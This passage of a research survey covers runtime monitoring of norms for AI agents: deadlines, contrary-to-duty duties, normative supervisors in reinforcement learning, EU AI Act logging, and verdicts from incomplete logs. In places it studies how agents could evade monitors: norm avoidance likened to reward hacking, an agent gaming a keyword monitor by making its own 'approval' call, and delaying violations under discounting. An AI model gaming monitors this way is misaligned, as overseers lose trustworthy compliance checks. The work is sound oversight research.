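All the obligations that Kekatos and colleagues tested are maintenance obligations, and an agent that did nothing would comply with all of them. Besides the rules above, they wrote several with time limits and checked them on artificial logs. One forbids an export unless somebody consented within the last 24 hours, and another forbids operating a device three times within six hours. MonPoly gave the right verdict on all 1,400 artificial logs, which shows that it handles the time limits correctly but not that the rules catch real violations.

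The same research group's *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* states that none of its rules is an obligation about the future. It gives "the casualty must reach a surgical facility" as a duty that its framework cannot express. One of its source policies does contain an achievement obligation, that urgent casualties "are to be evacuated within the hour". The formula turns this into a rule that the aircraft may launch for an urgent casualty only if the report of the casualty is no more than an hour old.

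That turns the duty into a prohibition on launching late. The agent violates nothing if it never launches the aircraft. If it tries to launch after 61 minutes, the monitor reports a violation and the surrounding software refuses the launch, although a late evacuation is surely better than none. The original duty is perdurant, so the formula should have required a launch within the hour and, failing that, as soon as possible.

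Sapien has a similar limit. Tiffany and colleagues say that it prevents unauthorised calls but does nothing if an attacker persuades the agent to stop working. This is because Sapien checks only whether the run is the *beginning* of an allowed sequence. The policy "read_inbox . send_email", for example, permits an agent to read the inbox and then stop. A monitor could also use the automaton at the end of a session to test whether the run is a *complete* allowed sequence, which would turn the same policy into an achievement obligation.

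Other recent work does include duties to act. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* gives the example G(tool_call ⇒ X verify_output), in which G means "always" and X means "at the next step". This is an achievement obligation with a one-step deadline, since the agent must check the output of every tool call in the step after the call. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* also covers achievement obligations, and its monitor reminds an agent of its open duties at the end of a session. *AgentLTL* (2026) uses trace verification to measure whether agents follow procedures. Procedures usually consist of steps that somebody must carry out, so this approach suits achievement obligations too.

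Contrary-to-duty obligations are much rarer. The closest example among these systems is Agent Behavioral Contracts, which *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* describes as covering preconditions, invariants, governance policies and recovery. Recovery resembles norm C because it happens after something has gone wrong, but it is a contrary-to-duty obligation only if the agent can fail to carry it out and the monitor reports that failure separately from the original one.

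General-purpose prohibitions can conflict with duties to repair violations. Suppose the customer-service agent exports a file without approval and then deletes the copy, as norm C requires. Deletion is a destructive action, and the log contains no approval, so a monitor checking the first of Kekatos and colleagues' five obligations would report the repair as a second violation. A company that uses such rules needs an exception for deletions that norm C requires.

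### Language models as violation detectors

Some norms depend on what a message means. A monitor for norm A has to determine whether an email acknowledges the complaint, which a rule about tool names cannot do. According to Kekatos and colleagues, about 29% of the STAC cases involve harmful text or similar content failures, which their rules can detect only indirectly, through the act of sending.

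A monitor can use a language model to check the messages for norm violations. *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) compared the answers of ChatGPT-4, Mixtral 7B and Llama 2 7B with a majority judgement on whether norms had been violated. ChatGPT-4 showed promise, and Mixtral 7B was some distance behind. All three models are now very old, so their ranking matters less than the method.

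There are good reasons to give a language model a smaller task than reading the whole log and deciding whether the agent complied. Kaptein and colleagues want policies to be deterministic, so that an auditor who repeats the evaluation gets the same result. They allow a language model to judge another agent's work, but treat its judgement as one more step in the path. Sapien similarly asks a language model narrow yes-or-no questions about particular values, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document.

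For norm A, the company could ask a model whether a message acknowledges complaint c and record the answer as an event. MonPoly would then check the 48-hour deadline. If the customer disputed the verdict, a person could reread that one message without repeating the rest of the check.

The record should also show that the event came from a model's judgement. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* uses the verdicts "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated" for this purpose. Heuristic components in its framework can produce only these two verdicts, and the operator chooses whether a presumed violation blocks the action or goes to a person. The heuristic component in the experiments is a simple list of cue words, but a language model could replace it.

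*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the right response to a violation depends on the agent's reasons, so detecting violations is not enough. For example, a driverless taxi should be fined for speeding to save time, but not for speeding because its passenger has a medical emergency. The paper also distinguishes agents that break a norm to protest against it from agents that break norms to be seen breaking them.

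A log of tool calls rarely contains the reasons that might excuse a violation, and an agent's own explanation may be false. For contrary-to-duty norms, the company also has to distinguish penalties from repairs. If an agent exported a file without approval in a real emergency, the company might excuse the violation but would still want the agent to notify the data officer and delete the copy.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

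European law will require some companies to keep logs of this kind. Article 12 of the EU AI Act (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*) requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the systems after they reach the market, and oversee their operation.

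For most systems, the article does not specify which events to record. It sets minimum log contents for only one category in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article does not specifically require logs to include approvals, the identity of a copied file, or the other details needed to check norms M and C.

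Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. *Record-Keeping*, a company compliance guide from BAUER GROUP, gives the same minimum under Article 26(6) for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

None of these duties applies yet. Kaptein and colleagues expected in March 2026 that the rules for high-risk systems would take effect that August, but the European Union postponed them in July. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI, such as safety components, in products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply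 by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

Technical standards could eventually settle what a log should contain. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, has appeared and the rest are still in development.

An ordinary customer-service agent is probably not a high-risk system, so its owner may have no duty under these articles. Even for a high-risk agent, six months of logs would cover the 48 hours of norm A and the 30 days of norm K, but would not be enough for norm M, because approvals under it never expire. The company should therefore keep the record of each approval even after it deletes the rest of the log.

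## What changes when the monitor can also steer the agent?

If a monitor only reports an unapproved export, the file has still leaked. If the monitor sits between the agent and its tools, it can refuse the export instead. To do this, it needs only the automaton for norm M. It looks up the state that a proposed call would lead to and refuses the call if that state is labelled "violated for good".

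Norm A is different because missing a deadline isn't an action that a program can block. At most, the program can block every tool except the one that sends acknowledgements, and the agent may still do nothing.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a related difference. In its design, a duty to act ties the agent to one action in every state, while a moral constraint usually leaves it free to pursue its own task. A program that enforces duties to act therefore has to choose the agent's actions. For a task as simple as deleting a copy, the company might as well have ordinary software do it at hour 23.

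Some unapproved exports will bypass the monitor's block, so norm C is still needed. Secondary duties are also needed when norms conflict so that every available action violates one of them. These duties are hard to test because an agent that never violates its primary duty never shows whether it would fulfil the secondary one. An experiment therefore has to bring about a violation first.

### The normative supervisor

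Most of the experiments use *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. It learns a *policy*, which determines its action in each state, and tries to maximise its total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight.

Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori introduced the *normative supervisor* for such agents in 2021. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, describes how it works at each step:

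1. The supervisor translates the current state and the norms into defeasible rules.
2. A theorem prover works out which actions the norms forbid.
3. The supervisor removes those actions, and the agent takes the one it values most among the rest.
4. If no action complies, a "lesser evil" component scores each action by how much of the norm system it violates, and the supervisor offers only those that violate least.

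The usual test is the arcade game Pac-Man. The player eats food pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts, but can eat the ghosts for extra points after swallowing a "power pellet". A "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts, so complying means giving up those points. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) reports that agents under the supervisor averaged 0.02 and 0.04 violations per game. An earlier method from 2019, which inferred rewards from demonstrations, averaged 0.03. These figures cover only compliance with a prohibition.

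*Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) points out a serious weakness in the supervisor. The agent has no information about the norms, so it can't plan around them or learn to avoid situations where it can't comply. A customer-service agent like this might promise a customer a file and find out that it lacks approval only when it tries to send it.

### When every action breaks a rule

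One remedy is to use the supervisor during training. In Neufeld's 2022 method, the supervisor penalizes the agent whenever the theorem prover shows that the chosen action is forbidden, but doesn't block the action. Trained this way, Pac-Man learned to leave the ghosts alone whatever the size of the penalty.

However, the method could not handle contrary-to-duty obligations. It gave every violation the same penalty, so when every available action violated something, the agent chose among them by ordinary reward alone.

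Neufeld demonstrates the problem in a game called the Travelling Merchant. A merchant collects wood and ore to sell at a market, but bandits attack in dangerous areas. The merchant can then fight or unload its goods for them. Suppose one norm forbids entering dangerous areas, and a secondary norm requires a merchant under attack there to unload. The penalties during an attack would be:

| Action | Violations | Penalty for any violation | Penalty per violation |
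|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | Being in the area; not unloading | −1 | −2 |
| Unload | Being in the area | −1 | −1 |

Under the first kind of penalty, the merchant fights to keep its goods. Neufeld's solution, *violation counting*, corresponds to the last column and does in training what the "lesser evil" component does at run time.

Counting violations is still crude because it treats them all as equal. Leaking one customer's file would count as better than acknowledging two complaints late. A company would need to give each norm its own penalty.

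Unlike blocking, training may still let the agent take a forbidden action. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) tested both approaches on simple computer games and concluded that each was effective but flawed and that they work best together.

### Forcing the agent into a violation

Two studies from 2024 tested secondary duties by making a violation unavoidable.

In the first, Neufeld and colleagues used *normative restraining bolts*, which attach a separate penalty to a violation formula for each norm. (The name comes from a device in *Star Wars* that makes droids obey.) An automaton for each formula follows the run and triggers the penalty. The merchant had two norms:

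- **Primary**: never enter a dangerous area. The violation formula is ◇at_danger, with a penalty of 5.
- **Secondary**: when attacked there, unload. The violation formula is ◇(at_danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload), with a penalty of 120.

The game required the merchant to keep moving towards the market, which took it through one dangerous area. Without norms, the merchant chose the route with the most resources and fought the bandits. After 5,000 training games with the norms, it unloaded its goods in the first dangerous area and then avoided a second one, although crossing the second would have brought more resources. This is a single illustrative run, so we can't estimate a failure rate from it.

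The merchant avoided the second area only because each automaton resets after a violation. Without the reset, the automaton would have stayed in its final state and penalised the merchant whatever it did next, so a second violation would have added no penalty. The small state machine for norms M and C has a similar fault, since it ignores every export after the first unapproved one. This makes a monitor's report incomplete, and if the machine were used as a training signal, the agent would learn that further leaks add no penalty.

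Rewarding compliance instead can give the agent a reason to prolong the game, because a conditional norm counts as satisfied whenever its condition is false, so the agent would collect the reward just for staying in the game. Neufeld and colleagues give a small example in which the merchant may not cut wood and receives a reward r for every step without a violation. With a typical discount factor of 0.9, no value of r works, because r must exceed 103.1 to stop the merchant from cutting wood but must be below 60.0 to stop it from lingering among the bandits to collect more rewards.

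The second study, *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024), uses the example of a drone carrying a heart for transplant across a small grid in high winds. Each move succeeds 70% of the time, and otherwise the drone slips in another direction. A high reward at a checkpoint gives the drone a primary duty to get there on the next move with a probability of at least 0.7. If it slips north, towards a playground, it has a secondary duty to return to the start with a probability of at least 0.6 and try again. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas forced the drone north and used a model checker to verify the secondary duty from there.

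This check covers every possible continuation, whereas the merchant example covers a single run. But in their logic, an agent ought to do whatever its reward-maximising policy brings about. The check therefore shows only that going back is the best move given the drone's rewards, not that the drone obeys a rule somebody else wrote. If the rewards favoured flying over the playground, the same logic would oblige the drone to do that.

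In the same study, blocking violations did not by itself teach agents to comply. Agents in 24 random grid worlds were required to avoid squares with coins with a probability above 0.75, although coins brought extra reward. While they explored, a *shield* blocked any action that would violate this obligation. Agents that learned only from reward behind the shield complied with an average probability below 0.2 once it was removed. When the learning method also adjusted the policy towards compliance, the probability rose to around the required level. A company that relies on a shield should therefore not treat a clean log as evidence that the agent would comply without it.

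### Computed penalties and harder games

Neufeld and colleagues had found the penalties of 5 and 120 by trial and error. In 2025, they published an algorithm that computes the smallest penalties that make the agent follow a given ranking of norms. For the same two norms, it computes penalties of 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for failing to unload. With these penalties, the merchant again unloads in the first area and avoids the second.

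The failure to unload carries the larger penalty in both versions because a penalty has to outweigh what the agent would gain by breaking the norm, and the merchant loses all its goods when it unloads. The larger penalty doesn't mean that failing to unload is the more serious violation, so copying the fines from a company's disciplinary code into a training signal would be a mistake.

The algorithm comes with a guarantee, but a weaker one than it may seem. If no norms conflict, a *maximally compliant* policy minimises the expected discounted number of violations of each norm:

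E[Σₜ γᵗ · v(t)]

Here v(t) is 1 if the agent violates the norm at step t and 0 otherwise, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, two violations seven steps from now count as 0.96, less than one violation now, so an agent could satisfy the guarantee by delaying violations.

A ban can also keep an agent from doing its task. When the merchant's only norm was a ban on dangerous areas, it circled near its home until the game timed out. When Neufeld and colleagues added a higher-ranked duty to reach the market before sunset, the merchant crossed one dangerous area to get there and avoided the other. Computing the penalties for these two norms took about two and a half hours on one processor core and up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

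That cost rules out larger games, so Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler search for penalties instead. They try 100 combinations, train agents with each, and score the results by:

ζ = (average score ÷ maximum score) + Σᵢ b^w(i) · (1 − average violations of norm i ÷ maximum violations)

A higher rank w(i) gives norm i more weight. The value of b is 10, which is low enough that a large improvement on a minor norm can outweigh a slight deterioration on a major one. The argument for allowing this is that, under a strict ranking, a self-driving car whose first priority is to avoid collisions would never leave the garage.

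The paper's hardest test puts Pac-Man in a maze with two ghosts under three norms. The "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts. A higher-ranked "hungry" norm requires Pac-Man to eat one before its score reaches 100, so it has to break one of the two. The third norm is a secondary duty to stop for a turn after eating a ghost. The agents were neural networks trained with two standard methods, deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). For each method, 20 separately trained agents played 10,000 test games apiece.

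| Agent | Ghosts eaten per game | "Hungry" violations per game | Failures to stop per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no norms | 3.71 | 0.65 | 3.43 | 84% |
| PPO, no norms | 3.64 | 0.73 | 3.39 | 85% |
| DQN, three norms | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.0 | 77% |
| PPO, three norms | 1.10 | 0.03 | 0.0032 | 90% |

This is much better evidence than the merchant's single run. Both kinds of agent usually ate one ghost, as the conflict required, and almost always stopped afterwards. Neufeld and colleagues give PPO's failure rate as 0.08% of all possible violations. But the duty to stop applies only after Pac-Man has eaten a ghost, so the rate should be measured per ghost eaten, and 0.0032 failures for 1.10 ghosts is about 0.3%. That is still very low, though the duty is easy to meet, because stopping loses Pac-Man one turn, worth one point, while the merchant had to give up everything it was carrying.

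The achievement obligation was harder to learn. When the agents learned from images of the screen instead of a list of features, training failed on the sets of norms that combined "hungry" with the vegan norm. The penalty for not eating a ghost arrives only when the score reaches 100, long after the decisions that caused it. Norm A would have the same problem, since its penalty would arrive 48 hours after the complaint.

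Other recent work steers agents without testing secondary duties in this way. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, maximise reward among the policies that satisfy a deontic constraint, but leave conflicts between norms for future work. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) compares five designs for a rescue agent that may not enter hazardous areas. The three designs with a "deontic repair" mechanism never violated a norm, so no duty that depends on entering a hazard could have arisen. One of them completed 81.3% of its assigned tasks, against 72.6% for a task-only agent. It completed more because crossing a hazard took extra time in this version of the test, so the result doesn't show that agents can generally comply without completing fewer tasks.

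Agents can also learn to get around norms. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls this *norm avoidance* and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend. In some of the paper's test environments, the agent itself can trigger the condition that switches a norm off. The keyword monitor that treated an agent's own call to "confirm_for_deletion" as an approval has the same weakness. When it was used only for monitoring, it missed a violation, but an agent trained on its verdicts could learn to make that call before every deletion.

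### From small games to language-model agents

The failure rates from these games don't indicate how often a language-model agent would neglect norm C. Pac-Man chooses among five actions, and the game records when it eats a ghost, whereas a customer-service agent can write any message, and software has to decide whether that message acknowledges a complaint. Neufeld and colleagues warn that errors in labeling events like this would lead to missed and undeserved penalties.

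The "lesser evil" method is also hard to apply to AI agents, because nobody can list and score every email an agent might send. A supervisor could instead ask the agent for several proposals and choose the least bad one, but the agent might leave out a better option.

Training is another obstacle. The Pac-Man agents with three norms needed 20 million steps, and they learned the penalty for eating ghosts by eating them. A company can't train its agent by letting it leak real files, and a company that rents its model may not be able to retrain it. However, a language-model agent can read the norms in its instructions, and a program that blocks a call can return the reason. The agent is therefore probably better than the supervised Pac-Man at planning around a block, although it may still ignore what it has read.

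The arguments about penalties carry over to language model agents better than the numerical results do, because the arguments don't depend on the size of the environment. Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, and no agent can learn which action is least bad if every available action gets the same penalty.

The method of forcing a violation also applies here. A company could start its agent in a simulated workplace where the log already contains an unapproved export, the copy is still on the disk, and 20 hours remain before the deadline. It could then count how often the agent notifies the data officer and deletes the copy in time. The test should include runs in which the agent made the export itself, since an agent might report somebody else's leak more readily than its own.

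## What can be concluded when a log has gaps or two logs disagree?

So far the customer-service agent's log has been complete and accurate, but real logs are often incomplete and inaccurate. If the logging system loses the entry for a supervisor's approval, the monitor will report a violation even though the agent did nothing wrong. The monitor will also miss a real violation, such as a leaked file, if the system loses the entry for the unapproved export.

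### How entries go missing

Taleb, Khoury and Hallé, in *Runtime Verification Under Access Restrictions*, describe several ways a log can misrepresent a run. Disks fail, and links between machines drop. Developers write many logging statements by hand and may give two different events the same message, so that opening a file and opening a network connection both appear as "open". They also assign severity levels rather unreliably, and a monitor that reads only one level misses entries at the others. Some systems discard events on purpose when they are busy.

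These faults differ in how much the monitor can find out about them:

| Fault | Example | What the monitor can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Marked gap | Entry numbers jump from 41 to 44 | Two entries are missing at about this time |
| Silent omission | Agent pastes a file into an email, and nothing logs an export | Nothing |
| Corrupted entry | An entry has a readable time but an unreadable action | Something happened at that time |
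| Contradiction | Agent's log contains a deletion, but the storage system's log rules it out | At least one log is wrong |

Numbering log entries shows how many are missing, which can be enough to decide whether an agent complied even if nobody recovers them. Suppose an agent may handle at most 50 files a day, each file takes one entry, and today's log shows 45 files with three entries missing. The agent handled at most 48 files, so it complied. But numbering can't reveal events that the logger never recorded, because those events never got a number.

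Two logs don't contradict each other just because one has an entry that the other lacks. If the agent's log contains an email to the customer and the mail server's log doesn't, the two contradict each other only if the mail server records every email.

### Treating absence as proof

MonPoly makes a *closed-world assumption*, treating anything missing from the log as something that did not happen. *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems* (Criado, 2018) contrasts this with an *open-world assumption*, under which a statement missing from the monitor's knowledge may be true or false.

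Under the closed-world assumption, a single lost entry can produce any of these wrong verdicts:

| What happened | Lost entry | Norm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acknowledged the complaint at hour 30 | Acknowledgement | A | Violated |
| Supervisor approved the export, then agent made it | Approval | M | Violated |
| Agent exported a file without approval | Export | M | No violation |
| Agent deleted an approved copy at hour 100 | Deletion | K | No violation |

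Losing the record of a required act or a permission leads to a false accusation, while losing the record of a forbidden act leads to a false clearance. The second row is a particular worry for AI agents because the records in current agent benchmarks contain hardly any approvals.

### What a gap can hide

A safer method considers every *completion* of the log, or every full history consistent with it. The monitor reports "violated" only if the agent violates the norm in every completion, "met" only if the agent complies in every completion, and "undecided" otherwise. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) defines a monitor's verdicts in this way. The monitor reports a violation only if there is one in every run that it cannot distinguish from the actual run.

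Suppose there is a gap while an obligation is in force, and the gap could contain any event. Maintenance and achievement obligations then behave in opposite ways:

| Obligation | If the log contains the relevant act | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance (a forbidden act) | Violated | Undecided, because the gap may hide a breach |
| Achievement (a required act) | Met | Undecided, because the gap may hide fulfilment |

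If a log has a gap during the period an obligation covers, nobody can use it to certify that the agent met a maintenance obligation or to declare an achievement obligation violated. Norm K forbids the agent to delete an approved copy for 30 days. If the log has a gap between hours 200 and 210, a deletion recorded outside the gap would still prove a violation, but a log with no recorded deletions would not prove compliance. Finding the copy in storage at hour 725 wouldn't prove it either, because the agent could have deleted the copy and restored it. For norm A, a gap between hours 20 and 25 means that a customer with no recorded acknowledgement may have received one during the gap.

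In a live run, an obligation may be undecided because its period has not ended, and that uncertainty lasts only until the period ends. If it is undecided because log entries are missing, it stays undecided until somebody recovers the entries or finds other evidence, which may never happen. A company should therefore label the two cases differently.

The position of the gap also matters. A gap between hours 50 and 60 can't affect the verdict on an acknowledgement that was due by hour 48. If early fulfilment counts, a gap before the obligation came into force can affect the verdict. If the log has a gap before hour 48 and records an acknowledgement at hour 55, the agent certainly answered the customer, but we can't tell whether it did so on time.

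Norm M is harder to check than norm K because an approval ends the prohibition. An export after a gap doesn't prove a violation, since the file may have been approved during the gap. Approvals under M never expire, so after one gap in which a supervisor could have approved any file, the monitor can never again declare a violation for any of those files. If approvals expired after 30 days, the monitor could declare violations again 30 days after the gap ended. This seems a better reason to let approvals expire than saving memory.

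### Calculating with unknown values

A long log has too many completions for a monitor to check one by one. Three-valued logic is faster but slightly less precise. In a model from David Basin's research group, which Taleb and colleagues summarise, each possible event at each moment has the value T if it happened, F if it did not, and ? if nobody knows.

The monitor then needs rules for combining these values. The usual ones go back to the logician Stephen Kleene, and *Formal Specification and Integration of Distributed Security Policies* (2016) uses the same tables for "and" and "or". The cases that involve an unknown value are:

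| p | q | p ∧ q | p ∨ q |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | ? | ? | T |
| F | ? | F | ? |
| ? | ? | ? | ? |

The negation of ? is also ?. A statement with an unknown part is T or F only when the unknown value makes no difference. For example, "F and ?" is F because the statement is false whatever the second part is.

The temporal operators follow the same rules, because "once in the past" is a long "or" over earlier moments and "always" is a long "and" over later ones. Suppose the log has a marked gap between hours 2 and 4, contains no approval, and shows an export at hour 5. The monitor evaluates the violation formula for norm M as follows:

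1. approve(f) is ? during the gap and F at every other moment.
2. ◆approve(f) at hour 5 joins these values with "or", which gives ?.
3. ¬◆approve(f) is therefore ? as well.
4. export(f) is T, so export(f) ∧ ¬◆approve(f) is T ∧ ?, which is ?.

The verdict is "undecided". If somebody recovers the missing entries and finds no approval, the value in step 1 becomes F throughout and the monitor reports a violation. Filling a gap can turn ? into T or F, but it never changes a T or an F. An operator can therefore act on a definite result before the rest of the log arrives.

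The loss of precision appears when unknown values depend on each other. Suppose a supervisor must answer every request by approving or rejecting it, and a corrupted entry is certainly one or the other. "Approve" and "reject" are each ?, so "approve or reject" is also ?, even though the supervisor answered in every completion.

Taleb and colleagues avoid this by replacing the corrupted entry with the set of events it could be. Their monitor follows all the resulting runs together and reports every verdict that at least one run produces. In this example, both possible runs comply, so the only verdict is "met". Running time is proportional to the log's length, and they report that the method can handle a million events and monitors with more than a billion states.

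When the possible runs lead to different verdicts, the monitor also gives the fraction of runs that lead to each. This fraction can be a poor indication of how likely each verdict is, though Taleb and colleagues treat it as one. If the missing entry before an export could be any of five events, only one of which is an approval, a fifth of the possible runs comply. If the designer adds five more event types, the fraction falls to a tenth, although the supervisor is no less likely to have approved the export.

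### When two logs disagree

The language from Basin's group also covers logs that disagree about whether an event took place. A cautious monitor can give the disputed event the value ? and continue as before, but it then treats a contradiction the same way as a gap. The difference is useful because a gap means that someone should look for the missing entries, whereas a contradiction means that one log is wrong, perhaps because somebody altered it. The philosopher Nuel Belnap's four-valued logic has separate values for missing and conflicting information, so a monitor that used it could report the two cases separately.

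Some companies will want a rule that settles disputes automatically. If at least one of two logs is right about each event, the best rule for norm M depends on what the company wants to avoid:

| Aim | Count an export if | Count an approval if |
|---|---|---|
| Never accuse the agent wrongly | Both logs contain it | Either log contains it |
| Never miss a violation | Either log contains it | Both logs contain it |

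A simpler rule, such as "always believe the agent's log", achieves neither aim unless that log happens to be reliable.

Logs can also agree on which events occurred without establishing their order. Basin and colleagues call a monitor's input a trace only if it records events in their true order. They mention two tools, POLIMON and TimelyMon, that accept input in other orders. *Runtime Verification of Traces under Recording Uncertainty*, by Wang, Ayoub and colleagues, considers a recorder that captures values but not exactly when they occurred. Its monitor allows for this by using a three-valued version of linear temporal logic.

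In *Monitoring Security Policies*, Klaedtke considers two logs whose events share timestamps. If each log has ten events with the same timestamp, there are 184,756 ways to merge them without changing the order within either log. Even when the policy is a simple formula about the past, deciding whether at least one merged order complies is NP-complete and deciding whether all of them do is coNP-complete, so no known method for either problem is fast in every case.

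Klaedtke's remedy is to put all events with the same timestamp into a single entry. This gives correct results for any policy that doesn't depend on the order of those events, although no program can determine in general whether an MFOTL formula has that property. One application was to a year of logs, containing 220 million entries, from a campaign that collected data from people's phones. A rule required that data deleted from one database also disappear from another within 60 seconds, and the formula accepted the two deletions in either order if they had the same timestamp. MonPoly took 17 minutes to check the easiest policy and an hour to check the hardest.

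Norm M does depend on the order of the approval and the export, and MonPoly accepts an approval in the same entry as the export. The company can also run a stricter formula that requires the approval at least a second before the export, and have a person examine any case where the two formulas give different results. If the two systems' clocks may differ by five minutes, the lenient formula should accept approvals up to five minutes after the export, and the strict one should require them at least five minutes before it.

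### Checking part of a policy and returning the rest

An auditor needs more than an "undecided" verdict to know what to do next. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) describes a program that checks as much of a policy as the log allows and returns a *residual policy* containing whatever still needs checking. The paper writes this as reduce(L, φ) = φ′, where L is the log, φ the policy and φ′ the residual policy.

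Their logs also use the values true, false and unknown. Some statements are unknown because they concern the future or because entries are missing. Others are *subjective*, meaning that a person has to judge them. For example, if the log records a message but not what it means, a person has to judge whether the message acknowledges a complaint.

Suppose the log is otherwise complete up to hour 60 and contains one complaint, c, at hour 0 and one message to the customer, m, at hour 30. For norm A, the program would work roughly as follows:

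1. It finds every complaint in the log, which here is only c.
2. It looks for messages to the customer within 48 hours of c and finds m.
3. It can't determine whether m acknowledges c, so it leaves that statement in the policy.
4. It returns the residual policy "m acknowledges c, and norm A holds for any complaint that later entries contain".

A person then reads m and records in the log whether it acknowledges c. If it does, the next run leaves only the part about later complaints. If the log has a gap, the residual policy for norm K would include the condition that the agent did not delete the copy during the gap.

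Garg and colleagues prove that the program always finishes and that the residual policy contains only statements that the log doesn't settle. They also prove that any extension of the log satisfies the original policy if and only if it satisfies the residual one. This last guarantee covers additions to the log but not corrections, so if an auditor finds a false entry, the company has to start again from the original policy.

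They applied the method to the 84 clauses in the privacy rule of HIPAA, a US law on health information, that cover disclosing information. They estimate that the program can settle every statement in 17 clauses and at least 80% of the statements in 24 others. In each of the other 43, then, more than a fifth of the statements need something else, usually a person's judgement. *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), the conference version of this work, reports that the program was fast enough for practical use in tests on simulated audit logs.

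### Hypothesising the missing events

In *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs*, Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues (2016) ask which missing events would make a log compliant. They use *abduction*, reasoning from observations to hypotheses that would explain them.

Their example is a simplified procedure for obtaining a permit of stay in Italy. EU citizens who stay for more than 30 days must get an identity certificate and present it before they receive the permit. Suppose a log contains a person's arrival, a certificate with no recorded time, and the issue of the permit. The method has three steps:

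1. The program turns the procedure into rules about which event must follow which. For example, getting the certificate must lead to presenting it.
2. It compares the events that the rules require with the entries in the log.
3. It tries to fill the differences with hypotheses. Here it assumes that the person got the certificate after arriving and presented it before receiving the permit.

The log is *conditionally compliant* because it needs these assumptions to match the procedure. A log that matches the whole procedure without assumptions is *strongly compliant*, a term that elsewhere means having no violations. A log is *non-compliant* if no assumptions can reconcile it with the procedure. The log in this example would be non-compliant if it also showed a check of the documents required from non-EU citizens, because nobody can follow both routes.

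Someone must also label each activity as always, possibly or never observable, and these labels can determine the verdict. Suppose the log shows an export without an approval. If the company labels approvals "always observable", the log is non-compliant with norm M. If it labels them "possibly observable", the program can assume an unrecorded approval before hour 5, and the log is conditionally compliant. The company should base the label on evidence, for instance by comparing a sample of the log with the supervisors' own records.

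Conditional compliance is a weak verdict because the program looks for assumptions that would clear the agent, not ones that would incriminate it. Even an empty log would be conditionally compliant with a procedure whose steps are all "possibly observable". Chesani and colleagues define strong compliance for logs that faithfully reflect what happened, so it doesn't exclude an export that nobody recorded. For norm M, strong compliance therefore doesn't mean that the agent complies in every completion of the log. The hypotheses are more useful than the verdicts because they specify what an auditor should look for, such as an approval of this file before hour 5.

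### Replacing the norm with one that the monitor can check

If a monitor can't observe what a norm is about, the company can have it check a different norm. Alechina and colleagues show how to choose one that never leads to a false accusation and misses as few violations as possible.

They write a conditional obligation as (c, O(φ), d). Once the condition c holds, the agent must bring about φ before the deadline d. A prohibition, (c, P(φ), d), forbids φ from the time c holds until d. For any statement φ, they define two statements that the monitor can check:

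- φ⁻ is true only when the observations guarantee φ.
- φ⁺ is true whenever the observations leave φ possible.

The new norms are then:

- **Obligation**: (c⁻, O(φ⁺), d⁻)
- **Prohibition**: (c⁻, P(φ⁻), d⁺)

Each change favours the agent. The obligation starts only when its condition certainly holds, anything that might fulfil it counts as fulfilment, and its deadline is treated as passed only when it certainly has. The prohibition covers only acts that are certainly forbidden, and it is treated as over as soon as it might have ended.

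In one of their examples, a road has a speed limit of 60 mph, cars travel at 60, 70 or 80, and the camera can only tell whether a car is going faster than 70. The new norm forbids driving faster than 70. It catches drivers at 80, misses those at 70 and never accuses those at 60. (For the version that obliges drivers to travel at 60, the paper prints the wrong description as φ⁺. By its own definition, φ⁺ should cover 60 and 70 mph.)

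Suppose the customer-service monitor can't interpret messages, and its clock may be wrong by up to an hour. The company could replace norm A with the approximation "if a customer submits the complaint form, the agent must send that customer some message within 49 hours". An agent that breaks this norm has certainly broken A, but an agent can comply with it by sending an irrelevant advertisement. Alechina and colleagues say that agents need to know which norms the system actually enforces to decide rationally whether to comply. That is a good reason for a company to keep the original norm in its agent's instructions rather than train the agent on the approximation.

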